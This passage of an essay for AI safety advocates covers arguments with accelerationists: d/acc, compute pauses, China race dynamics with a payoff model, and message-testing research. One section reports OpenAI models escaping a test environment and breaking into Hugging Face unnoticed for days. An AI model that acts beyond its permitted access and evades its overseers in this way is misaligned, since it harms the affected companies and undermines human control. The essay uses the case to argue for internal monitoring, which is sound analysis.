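| War and disaster | Satellite internet; equipment for living without long supply chains | People can communicate and survive when normal supplies fail |
| Disease | Air filters, far-ultraviolet light, tests of wastewater, fast vaccines | Fewer people catch a disease, and doctors notice it sooner |
| Hacking | Secure chips in phones; browsers that isolate programs from the rest of the computer | An attacker who breaks into one part cannot take over everything |
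| Deception | Community Notes on X, which shows corrections that people of opposing politics rate as helpful | Readers can spot false claims without a censor |

AI safety researchers objected that this would take too long. They argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, society also has to slow down the dangerous technologies. In his 2025 essay, Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received and offered two responses. He preferred legal liability, which doesn't require lawmakers to predict how AI will develop. He suggested that liability should cover users, developers, companies that offer AI as a service, and the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. Equipment owners would then have a reason to improve their security.

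If liability rules proved too weak, Vitalik Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military, to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, which largely prevents favouritism because no government could quietly exempt its own army. But each body would have a great deal of power, since it could stop nearly all industrial AI by refusing to sign, and an accelerationist would want to know who appoints its members.

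By November 2026 Buterin was using the same argument against some people who fear AI. Alexander had criticised "SURA" (Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness), the idea that employees who think their lab is reckless should resign and warn the public. He wanted to keep open a "Plan C", in which the labs that care most about safety build dangerous AI first, pause to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause.

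In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that Plan C is almost the same in practice as a nationalist plan to win the race, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys hurry to get ahead. If several labs adopted Plan C, each might treat the others as the threat. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) also describes his suggestion to divide a model's weights between several countries so that no single organisation holds them all. He claims only medium confidence in any of this.

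Buterin's reply is useful because it shows that someone can reject both a race and a single trusted controller. d/acc also requires less of a listener than a pause does. Buterin noticed in 2023 that safety advocates mostly told developers to stop, while e/acc supporters told them they were already heroes. d/acc gives developers something useful and profitable to build.

### Viruses and models that nobody can recall

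Engineered viruses are a hard test for d/acc. An attacker needs only one virus that works, while defenders have to prepare for many. Buterin pointed out in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the product within five days, and that nobody can tell from a released virus who made it. The threat of punishment may therefore fail to deter an attacker.

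Air filters work even against a virus nobody has identified. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number, and masks and staying at home cut the rest by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. But if the virus is as contagious as measles and each person would normally infect twelve others, each still infects 3.6 with the same measures. With four days between one infection and the next, 100 cases would lead to more than 700,000 new ones in four weeks. Buterin hopes people could receive a vaccine within a month of an outbreak. That would be extraordinarily fast, but still too late for many of them.

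Somebody also has to install the filters before the attack. A building owner pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, since preventing infections there also protects people elsewhere. Buterin accepts that defences like this need public funding, though he would prefer to decentralise decisions about how to spend it. A libertarian who likes d/acc will probably have to accept some taxes or building rules. Screening orders for dangerous genetic sequences would be cheaper, but it requires a gatekeeper.

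Open release poses a different problem because nobody can reverse it. The successes Buterin likes to cite, such as cleaner air and the recovering ozone layer, came from people noticing a problem and fixing it over decades. But a developer who discovers a week after release that a model can help design a pathogen can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Alexander thinks there will usually be time to react. He estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, and he expects a small AI-assisted attack to frighten governments into acting before a large one. The median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorist incidents he looked at is zero. But he concedes that attacks are so rare that a small one may not come in time. If people attempt them at random times, once every two years on average, there is about a 60% chance of none in a given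 year, and AI could improve a great deal in that year.

Six months may also be too short to prepare. In early December 2026, the American government and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to new forms of encryption after advances in codebreaking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, writes that such discoveries could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. Replacing encryption in banks, hospitals and old equipment usually takes years, so a six-month lead gives warning but not enough time to finish.

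None of this justifies banning every open model. Most are no more dangerous than models already available, so banning them would lose their benefits and make people almost no safer. A supporter of d/acc might accept a delay for the few that are clearly more dangerous. The developer would give the model to security teams and vaccine researchers first, then publish the weights after a fixed period unless an independent tester had found a specific danger. The law would need to set a maximum delay and allow an appeal, because otherwise the tester could block open models indefinitely.

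## Answering the argument about China

A law that delays American AI models does not stop Chinese developers from continuing. Many accelerationists conclude that if China does continue, it will get the most powerful AI first, and the United States will have given up its lead without making anyone safer, because the world will still face whatever danger that AI brings.

The argument depends on four assumptions: the American lead is short enough for a slowdown to lose it, China will keep developing AI at full speed, being first brings a large and lasting advantage, and the two countries cannot reach an agreement that each can trust. People who make the argument usually have one of these in mind more than the others, so it helps to ask which.

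### The size of the lead

Most estimates put China four to nine months behind the United States in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier models. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), took that to mean a gap of about six months.

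Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in performance, which seems to show that the American lead is small. But two models can have similar scores and still be months apart, especially on tests where both get nearly everything right. The lead may have shortened this year. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January, and McGuire considers K3, a Chinese model, the best open one. However, comparisons of released models leave out the stronger ones that American companies keep private.

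### Whether China would keep going

Chinese leaders say they want to keep AI under control. President Xi Jinping said at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that China and the United States should work together against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the state news agency's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued that AI threatened the Communist Party's rule and called for tighter control. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites his warning along with Chinese rules on deepfakes and on protecting children.

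Chen's warning is the more persuasive evidence, because a party that fears losing power has a selfish reason to avoid AI that nobody can control. But the same fear could make it want the best AI for watching its citizens, and rules on deepfakes don't show that it would hold back a frontier model. Chinese companies have shown little restraint so far. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it took from American labs. It then published the weights. An advocate can fairly say that China's leaders have reasons to fear uncontrolled AI, but not that they have already slowed down as a result.

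### What the winner would get

Nobody has good evidence on how much being first is worth, because nobody has built the kind of AI the argument is about. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and that did not stop the Soviet Union from getting them. Rivals can copy part of a new AI model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on the new model's answers to huge numbers of questions.

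AI that improves itself could give its owner a much larger advantage. The economist Samuel Hammond expects that once AI does all AI research, progress that used to take three to six months will take a day at most (quoted in Mowshowitz). At that speed, even a three-month lead would be enormous.

Someone who shares Hammond's forecast has a strong reason to fear coming second, but also to fear losing control of AI, because nobody could properly test one system before the next arrived. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary tool has less reason for either fear, and it is fair to ask them why a nine-month delay would let China dominate the world.

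### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

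The incident channel is still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff it, what counts as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, fears that without shared answers, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the November talks to cover checks on advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention them.

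After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but not this agreement. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), and he and Xi left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

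These agreements show that the two governments can agree on narrow measures while they compete, so it is too strong to say that no agreement with China is possible. But none of them limits how capable either country's AI may become, and an advocate who presents them as the beginning of a treaty on the pace of AI development is guessing.

### A small game

Suppose two countries are developing the same very powerful AI. Each values winning at 1, losing at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. Without a catastrophe, a racer can expect 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. If racing brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.60. A country that stops alone will lose, but its rival no longer has to hurry. If that lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10%, stopping alone is worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, so racing is better.

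Now suppose AI is more dangerous, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if both race and 20% if one stops. Racing is worth 0.375 and stopping alone is worth 0.40, so a purely selfish country should stop even though its rival continues. In general, stopping alone is better when the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race is less than two-thirds of the chance with a single developer.

Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on what each country should do if the other stops. Assume that if both stop until they know how to proceed safely, the risk falls to 2% and each still has an even chance of winning.

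| Risk if both race | Risk if one races | Both race | Stop alone | Race alone | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.735 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.735 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.735 |

If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. At 50%, they face a game of chicken, in which each should race if the other stops and stop if the other races. At 60%, each should stop whatever the other does.

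The game helps explain why Geoffrey Irving denied in 2026 that the frontier labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought industry-wide coordination would be far better than one lab stopping, and federal law and treaties better still, but he feared they might take years. His advice to stop at once makes sense at either of the higher risks in the table. At 50%, though, it is doubtful that other labs would follow, as he hoped, because a rival would gain by continuing alone.

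Irving was talking about labs, and the answer may be different for countries. An American executive might not mind much if another American company won. If losing is worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, racing and stopping alone are equally good even at the lowest risk in the table. An official who dreads Chinese dominance might value losing at 0.2. Then, even with a 50% risk, racing scores 0.30 and stopping alone scores 0.16. So the same person can consistently want a lab to stop and the country to continue. It helps to ask the official how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with human extinction. If it would be just as bad, no risk short of certain catastrophe could justify stopping alone.

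The game also leaves out the option of slowing down while staying ahead. Suppose the United States would have a 90% chance of winning at full speed, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it spent part of its lead on safety, it might have an 80% chance of winning and a 10% risk. If losing is again worth 0.5, full speed is worth 0.76 and the slower pace 0.81. Someone who rejects a halt could still accept this if they believe the extra time would reduce the risk.

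### Protecting the lead

Another reply is that the United States could lengthen its lead with export controls and better security. McGuire doubts that it can fully prevent distillation. He would instead cut Chinese companies off from American computing power. They need it for the parts of training that distillation can't replace and for selling their models worldwide. K3 is too large to run on an ordinary laptop, and American firms make almost all the chips that can run it.

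In November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Such controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, while they tried to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, but once they catch up, American export controls will matter much less.

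Security may be more urgent. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign state. If they race to superhuman AI before fixing this, China could steal it almost as soon as they build it. Going slower while companies improve their security could therefore leave America with a larger lead when superhuman AI arrives.

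An advocate who supports chip controls should also ask for part of the lead over China to be used for safety work. Otherwise, the listener may accept the controls and use the whole lead to develop AI faster.

### Leaving less to copy

If Chinese companies depend on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to distil and no new American methods to use or steal. These estimates imply that China would move at between a third and two-thirds of the American pace without this help. At that pace, a nine-month American pause would shorten the lead but not eliminate it.

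The estimate comes from people who want to slow AI, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt it. Chinese researchers might make more discoveries of their own once they had less to copy. The AI Futures Project proposes letting American companies speed up again if China came close to overtaking them, but officials might notice too late. The project expects that slowing down only in America would gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

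### Checking an agreement

An agreement would last only if each country could tell whether the other was keeping it. In the game with a 20% risk, both countries get 0.735 if they stop together. A country that secretly carries on gets 0.90 if it succeeds, but only 0.60 if its rival finds out in time and starts racing again. On average, cheating is therefore worse than stopping if the chance of being caught in time is above 55%. Inspectors can be imperfect, but they have to discover the cheating before it produces a decisive lead.

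Auditors with full access might be able to check a company, but a government can tamper with its own data centres or hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to develop equipment that can verify what chips are doing, such as monitors on the cables between them. One design would let a data centre run existing models for customers but not train new ones. Without this equipment, each country might have to turn off most of its AI chips to reassure the other.

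This reply is useful with someone who says China would cheat, because it makes cheating the problem to solve. They can support research on verification without trusting China or agreeing to a treaty. But nobody has shown that the verification equipment would work against a hostile state.

### Talk of a race

Some safety advocates worry that calling AI development a race encourages countries to race. In 2018 the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such language could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In the game, if speeches persuade an official that losing to China is worth 0.2 instead of 0.5, racing becomes the better choice at a 50% risk, even though AI is no less dangerous. If Chinese officials hear the same speeches and decide that America will never stop, they have less reason to propose a joint limit.

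History gives some support to the idea that talk of falling behind can drive an arms build-up. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen long-range missiles and that the gap favoured the United States. Kennedy's administration still went on to plan for 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. Fear of falling behind was only one reason for the build-up, so the example doesn't prove that talk of a gap caused it.

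The evidence about AI is weaker. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls the claim that any slowdown would lose the race "a self-serving con". He points out that many people who make this claim profit from AI, that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and that the administration that warns about China also reopened sales of Nvidia's chips there. These points are reasons to question particular speakers, but they don't show that the speakers' words have sped up AI development. Hyams also sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, so he has a side in the dispute. Bessent praised the agreement on military AI in the same interview in which he told American labs to keep their lead, so talk of competition does not prevent every kind of cooperation.

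An advocate can discuss China without endorsing a race to superintelligence. Protecting model weights, hospitals and the supply of chips would help the United States compete, and none of this requires building the most dangerous systems sooner. Telling listeners that their fear of China is a con will probably alienate them, because many people sincerely hold that fear.

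## What message tests show, and how to run one

An advocate can have good answers about cures, concentrated power and China without knowing which would persuade anyone. Researchers have tested messages about AI on voters, legislators and computer scientists. Their results can suggest what to try with accelerationists, but they are less predictive the further the participants' views were from accelerationism.

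### Executives' warnings and a real incident

In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to rate a message moment by moment. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with problems people already worried about, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks. The script ended with six measures, including federal tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

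The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent event.

The OpenAI models that escaped from their test environment in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and nobody there knew about it for several days, as Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded to them like scaremongering in July now seemed possible.

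Engagious called the effect sizable but gave neither the number of participants nor their scores. The script had also changed in other ways. It now admitted the dangers sounded like something from Hollywood, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming it made people dumber, which users had not believed about themselves. Any of these changes could have helped.

Participants in the July round supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who only wants incident reporting may not need to win an argument about extinction. In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Solution aversion would predict this, though Engagious did not randomly vary the remedy. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of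 these men supported a binding international agreement.

Engagious also tested a techno-optimist script, which did poorly. Participants doubted its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy, and did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, an idea Andreessen had promoted in 2023. But Engagious was looking for a message in favour of safety rules, so an accelerationist could reasonably ask to write the opposing script. The result also shows little about how to talk to people who already believe those promises.

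Accelerationists may also find the Hugging Face incident alarming and conclude that defenders need better AI sooner. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively". OpenAI argued that models good at hacking could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Within a week, according to Perrigo, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open AI tools for cyberdefence. An advocate who brings up the incident should therefore connect it to a particular request. For example, OpenAI's staff did not notice the attack for days, which is a reason to monitor models inside the company, whatever one thinks about open release.

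### Which dangers people find compelling

Messages about extinction had done badly in a larger test nine months before the incident. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw each message about three times.

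Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last of the six topics overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, so misuse may be a better subject than extinction for a conservative audience.

This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise all rate highly. But it only ranks the messages, so extinction could come last whether all six themes were persuasive or none were. Without a control group that read no messages, the test can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can also make the whole theme look weak. For example, one line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health.

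Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. They argue that concern about jobs and children could lead to audits and safety tests that also reduce catastrophic risk, but concede that it might lead only to shallow measures such as parental controls. Their advice probably doesn't suit accelerationists, because Andreessen rejects the fear of mass unemployment and many others look forward to automation. A listener who discovers that an advocate talks about jobs while worrying about extinction will also have a reason to distrust what the advocate says next.

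The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social problems, wanted people to understand how AI can reproduce discrimination. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews, focus groups and surveys with 8,255 Americans. Most of them took part in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute randomly assigned each participant to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing, according to its methods supplement.

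The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it has no awareness or consciousness. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure people who had said AI might one day take over. The institute counts that as a success because people who stop worrying about a takeover can think about bias instead.

The same finding is a warning for advocates who want to discuss loss of control, because many listeners apparently find the definition calming. It resembles Andreessen's argument that AI is only mathematics and code that people control. An advocate can accept that AI may have no feelings and explain that it doesn't need any to pursue a goal. A chess program can beat its programmer without wanting to win. Nobody has tested whether the definition would reassure people as much if they had just heard about Hugging Face.

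FrameWorks also found that people tend to blame harm from AI on whoever misused it, and so underestimate the need to regulate companies. Andreessen Horowitz takes a similar view of AI law, but someone who shares it may be applying a common assumption about tools. An example of harm that no user intended may therefore be more useful than an attack on investors.

### Conservatives and people who like AI

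American conservatives seem to worry about AI roughly as much as everyone else. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society.

The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation sponsored *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a May survey of 750 Republican voters. Of those voters, 83% were concerned that terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could use advanced AI to harm Americans, and 77% supported federal testing for national security risks before release. But the question about testing said that President Trump was considering the plan, so some people may have been supporting Trump more than the tests. A pollster could check this by leaving out his name for a random half of the sample.

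The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption of state AI laws, tested accelerationist rhetoric in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). The study surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra participants from five Republican states and Michigan, and showed participants quotations about AI without naming the speakers.

| Speaker, hidden from participants | Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
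|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life through faster science and higher productivity | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | America must help its companies win and remove red tape | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear | 32% | 31% |

Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment did much better, with 60% agreement. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans like AI more as an aid to science than as a duty to civilisation. Voters also wanted companies to pay for serious harm, with 69% supporting major penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Most voters therefore already take seriously a small part of what safety advocates mean by loss of control.

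Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI. In strongly Republican states, Trump voters reacted badly to Republicans who supported preemption, while Republicans in strongly Democratic states favoured such candidates. An advocate could mention this result to an official from Tennessee, but it concerns who should make the rules and doesn't show that these voters fear a catastrophe.

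People who like AI differ from the average voter. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 67% of voters opposed data centres in their area, but 68% of those who found AI innovative were in favour. People who like AI can also fear it. Using a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI heavily and are more willing than average to let it manage their money, but are acutely worried about their jobs. The researchers chose this group from twenty partly because its members were worried or felt exposed, and were likely to take political action, so we can't infer from it how common such worries are among people who like AI.

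In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany to build a Bayesian network, a map of which answers depend on which others. They estimated that 47% of people who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier also agreed, at least somewhat, that they feared it would become uncontrollable. Among people who thought the European Union's proposed AI law was too strict, 73% still wanted some legal requirements.

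They then built separate maps for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, and included people who saw both in each map. In the risk group, support for legal requirements depended partly on how people intended to vote. In the opportunity group, it depended only on what they thought of the EU's law. An advocate could take this as a reason to discuss the text of a bill with techno-optimists and avoid party politics. But these findings are only correlations, and most of these Germans probably held views far from accelerationism.

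In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which participants compared proposals for governing AI whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

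People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation (about 56% versus 44%). The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People preferred rules written by government to rules written by companies, though this preference was not clear for AI in the workplace, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Being on the left or the right made no difference to any of these choices.

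Participants with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did. They also preferred government authority more strongly, which is surprising for a group that resembles investors and founders in these respects. But people who fit this description include hospital managers and civil servants as well as venture capitalists. The experiment also treated safety and innovation as competing aims, so it can't show how people would respond to the argument that safety keeps progress going.

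### An evening lecture at Harvard

Few studies have measured people's beliefs before and after they heard a long case for extinction risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 discussing objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, and then took questions.

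*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared answers from 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. On average, they put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% afterwards, assuming companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

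The audience was unusual. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably already open to its argument. They also answered minutes after hearing it, when some may have felt pressure to agree. There was no comparison group that attended a different talk.

The differences between newcomers and experts are more useful. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but the Forecasting Research Institute's well-informed sceptics also barely changed their minds after weeks of discussion. An accelerationist who has argued about AI risk online for years is probably more like these experts and sceptics than like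 the newcomers, while a techno-optimist who has never thought about it may be much easier to persuade.

### Legislators and machine-learning researchers

Two older studies tested messages on people with more influence over AI than the average voter. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information or only a description of the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers then recorded who clicked on links, registered for a webinar or attended it.

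Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are proportional increases, so a 34% rise would take engagement from 10% to 13.4%. Messages about economic competition and about ethics did equally well, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true regardless of party.

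A click shows interest, not agreement, and an opponent may click to find out what the other side is planning. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had taken a position on AI, so the parties may respond less alike now. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a later study that surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states, examines whether this early bipartisanship is giving way to partisan conflict.

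In the other study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical texts by others in their field, complained about philosophical or speculative arguments, and wanted more experimental evidence. They gave low ratings to essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith that were popular among effective altruists.

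Gates and Burns asked how much people liked each text, agreed with it and learned from it. Commenters pointed out that these ratings don't show whether a text made anyone take the risk more seriously. Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts ranked first, but it spent little time on catastrophic risk, so readers had less to object to. One commenter suggested showing the same text under different authors' names to separate the effect of the writing from the writer's reputation. Many accelerationists are engineers and may have tastes similar to the researchers', but responses from 28 researchers in 2022 are weak evidence about them. There are also far more experiments to show accelerationists now than there were in 2022.

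### How many people a test needs

Anyone who wants better evidence about accelerationists will have trouble finding enough of them. Suppose half of accelerationists already support mandatory incident reporting, and an advocate hopes that a new message will raise this to 53%. In the simplest experiment, one group reads the message, another reads something unrelated, and both then answer the same question. If *p* is the share expected to support the measure without the message and *q* the share with it, each group needs about

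7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

people. The number 7.84 comes from two common standards. A useless message should appear to make a difference only 5% of the time, and the test should detect a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time. With *p* at 0.50 and *q* at 0.53, the formula gives about 4,350 people per group, or 8,700 altogether.

Eight percent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, but some of them would probably accept safety rules. If 5% of the public are accelerationists, the advocate would have to screen about 174,000 people to find 8,700 accelerationists. Detecting a larger effect would take far fewer people.

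| Accelerationists in each group | Smallest rise from 50% that the test can reliably detect | People to screen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 4,000 |
| 200 | 14 points | 8,000 |
| 400 | 10 points | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 40,000 |
| 4,350 | 3 points | 174,000 |

If a test with 100 people per group finds no effect, the message may still work. It probably doesn't raise support by 19 points, but few advocates would expect a page of text to have that large an effect.

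The screening questions also have to be very accurate. Suppose 90% of accelerationists pass the screening, but so do 5% of everyone else. If 500 out of 10,000 people are accelerationists, 450 of them would pass along with 475 others, so more than half of the participants would not be accelerationists. A message that raised support by six points among the others and had no effect on accelerationists would then appear to raise accelerationists' support by about three points.

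About a third of the voters Toscano and Stone surveyed agreed with Andreessen's quotation, but only 8% found AI exciting, so agreement with a single slogan is a poor way to screen participants. It would be better to ask people whether companies should develop AI as fast as possible and whether most attempts to slow it do harm, and to include only those who say yes to both.

### What smaller tests can show

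An advocate can avoid most of the screening by recruiting at startup events or through newsletters that accelerationists read. The recruits won't represent all accelerationists, but if the advocate assigns messages at random, the comparison between messages is still fair for the people who took part.

Asking about support both before and after the message also reduces the number of participants needed, because people's earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. If participants answer on a scale, and the correlation between earlier and later answers would be 0.8 without any message, the experiment needs only about 36% as many people, or about 1,570 per group instead of 4,350. But people may guess the purpose of the test or repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent.

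Interviews are good for finding objections, though they can't measure the size of an effect. If a fifth of accelerationists would raise a particular objection, there is about a 96% chance of hearing it at least once in 15 interviews. The advocate can then rewrite the message before paying for a larger test. Dial tests can also show at which sentence listeners lose patience.

Suppose Ana wants to know whether the Hugging Face incident persuades accelerationists more than warnings from executives do. She recruits 600 people and has a computer divide them into three equal groups. One group reads about the incident, another reads the executives' warnings, and a third reads about something unrelated, so that she can tell whether either message works at all. The two messages should be equally long and end with the same request. Otherwise, like Engagious, she won't know which difference mattered.

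Ben should read both messages first and point out anything inaccurate or unfair. Ana should also ask about the danger and the measure separately, because someone may support incident reports without becoming more worried. With 200 people per group, she can expect to detect a difference of about 14 points.

Anyone running a message test should decide beforehand which answer matters most, and publish the result even if it is disappointing. If she compared 18 useless messages with a control at the usual 5% standard, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one appeared to work, assuming the comparisons were independent. She should therefore test any surprisingly successful message again on new people.

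### Agreement, belief and action

A favourable answer in a survey commits people to nothing. They may give it to be polite or because they have just read one side of the argument, and then forget the subject within hours. Ana could make her test more realistic by following each message with the best reply an accelerationist can write, because outside the experiment somebody like Ben will usually give one.

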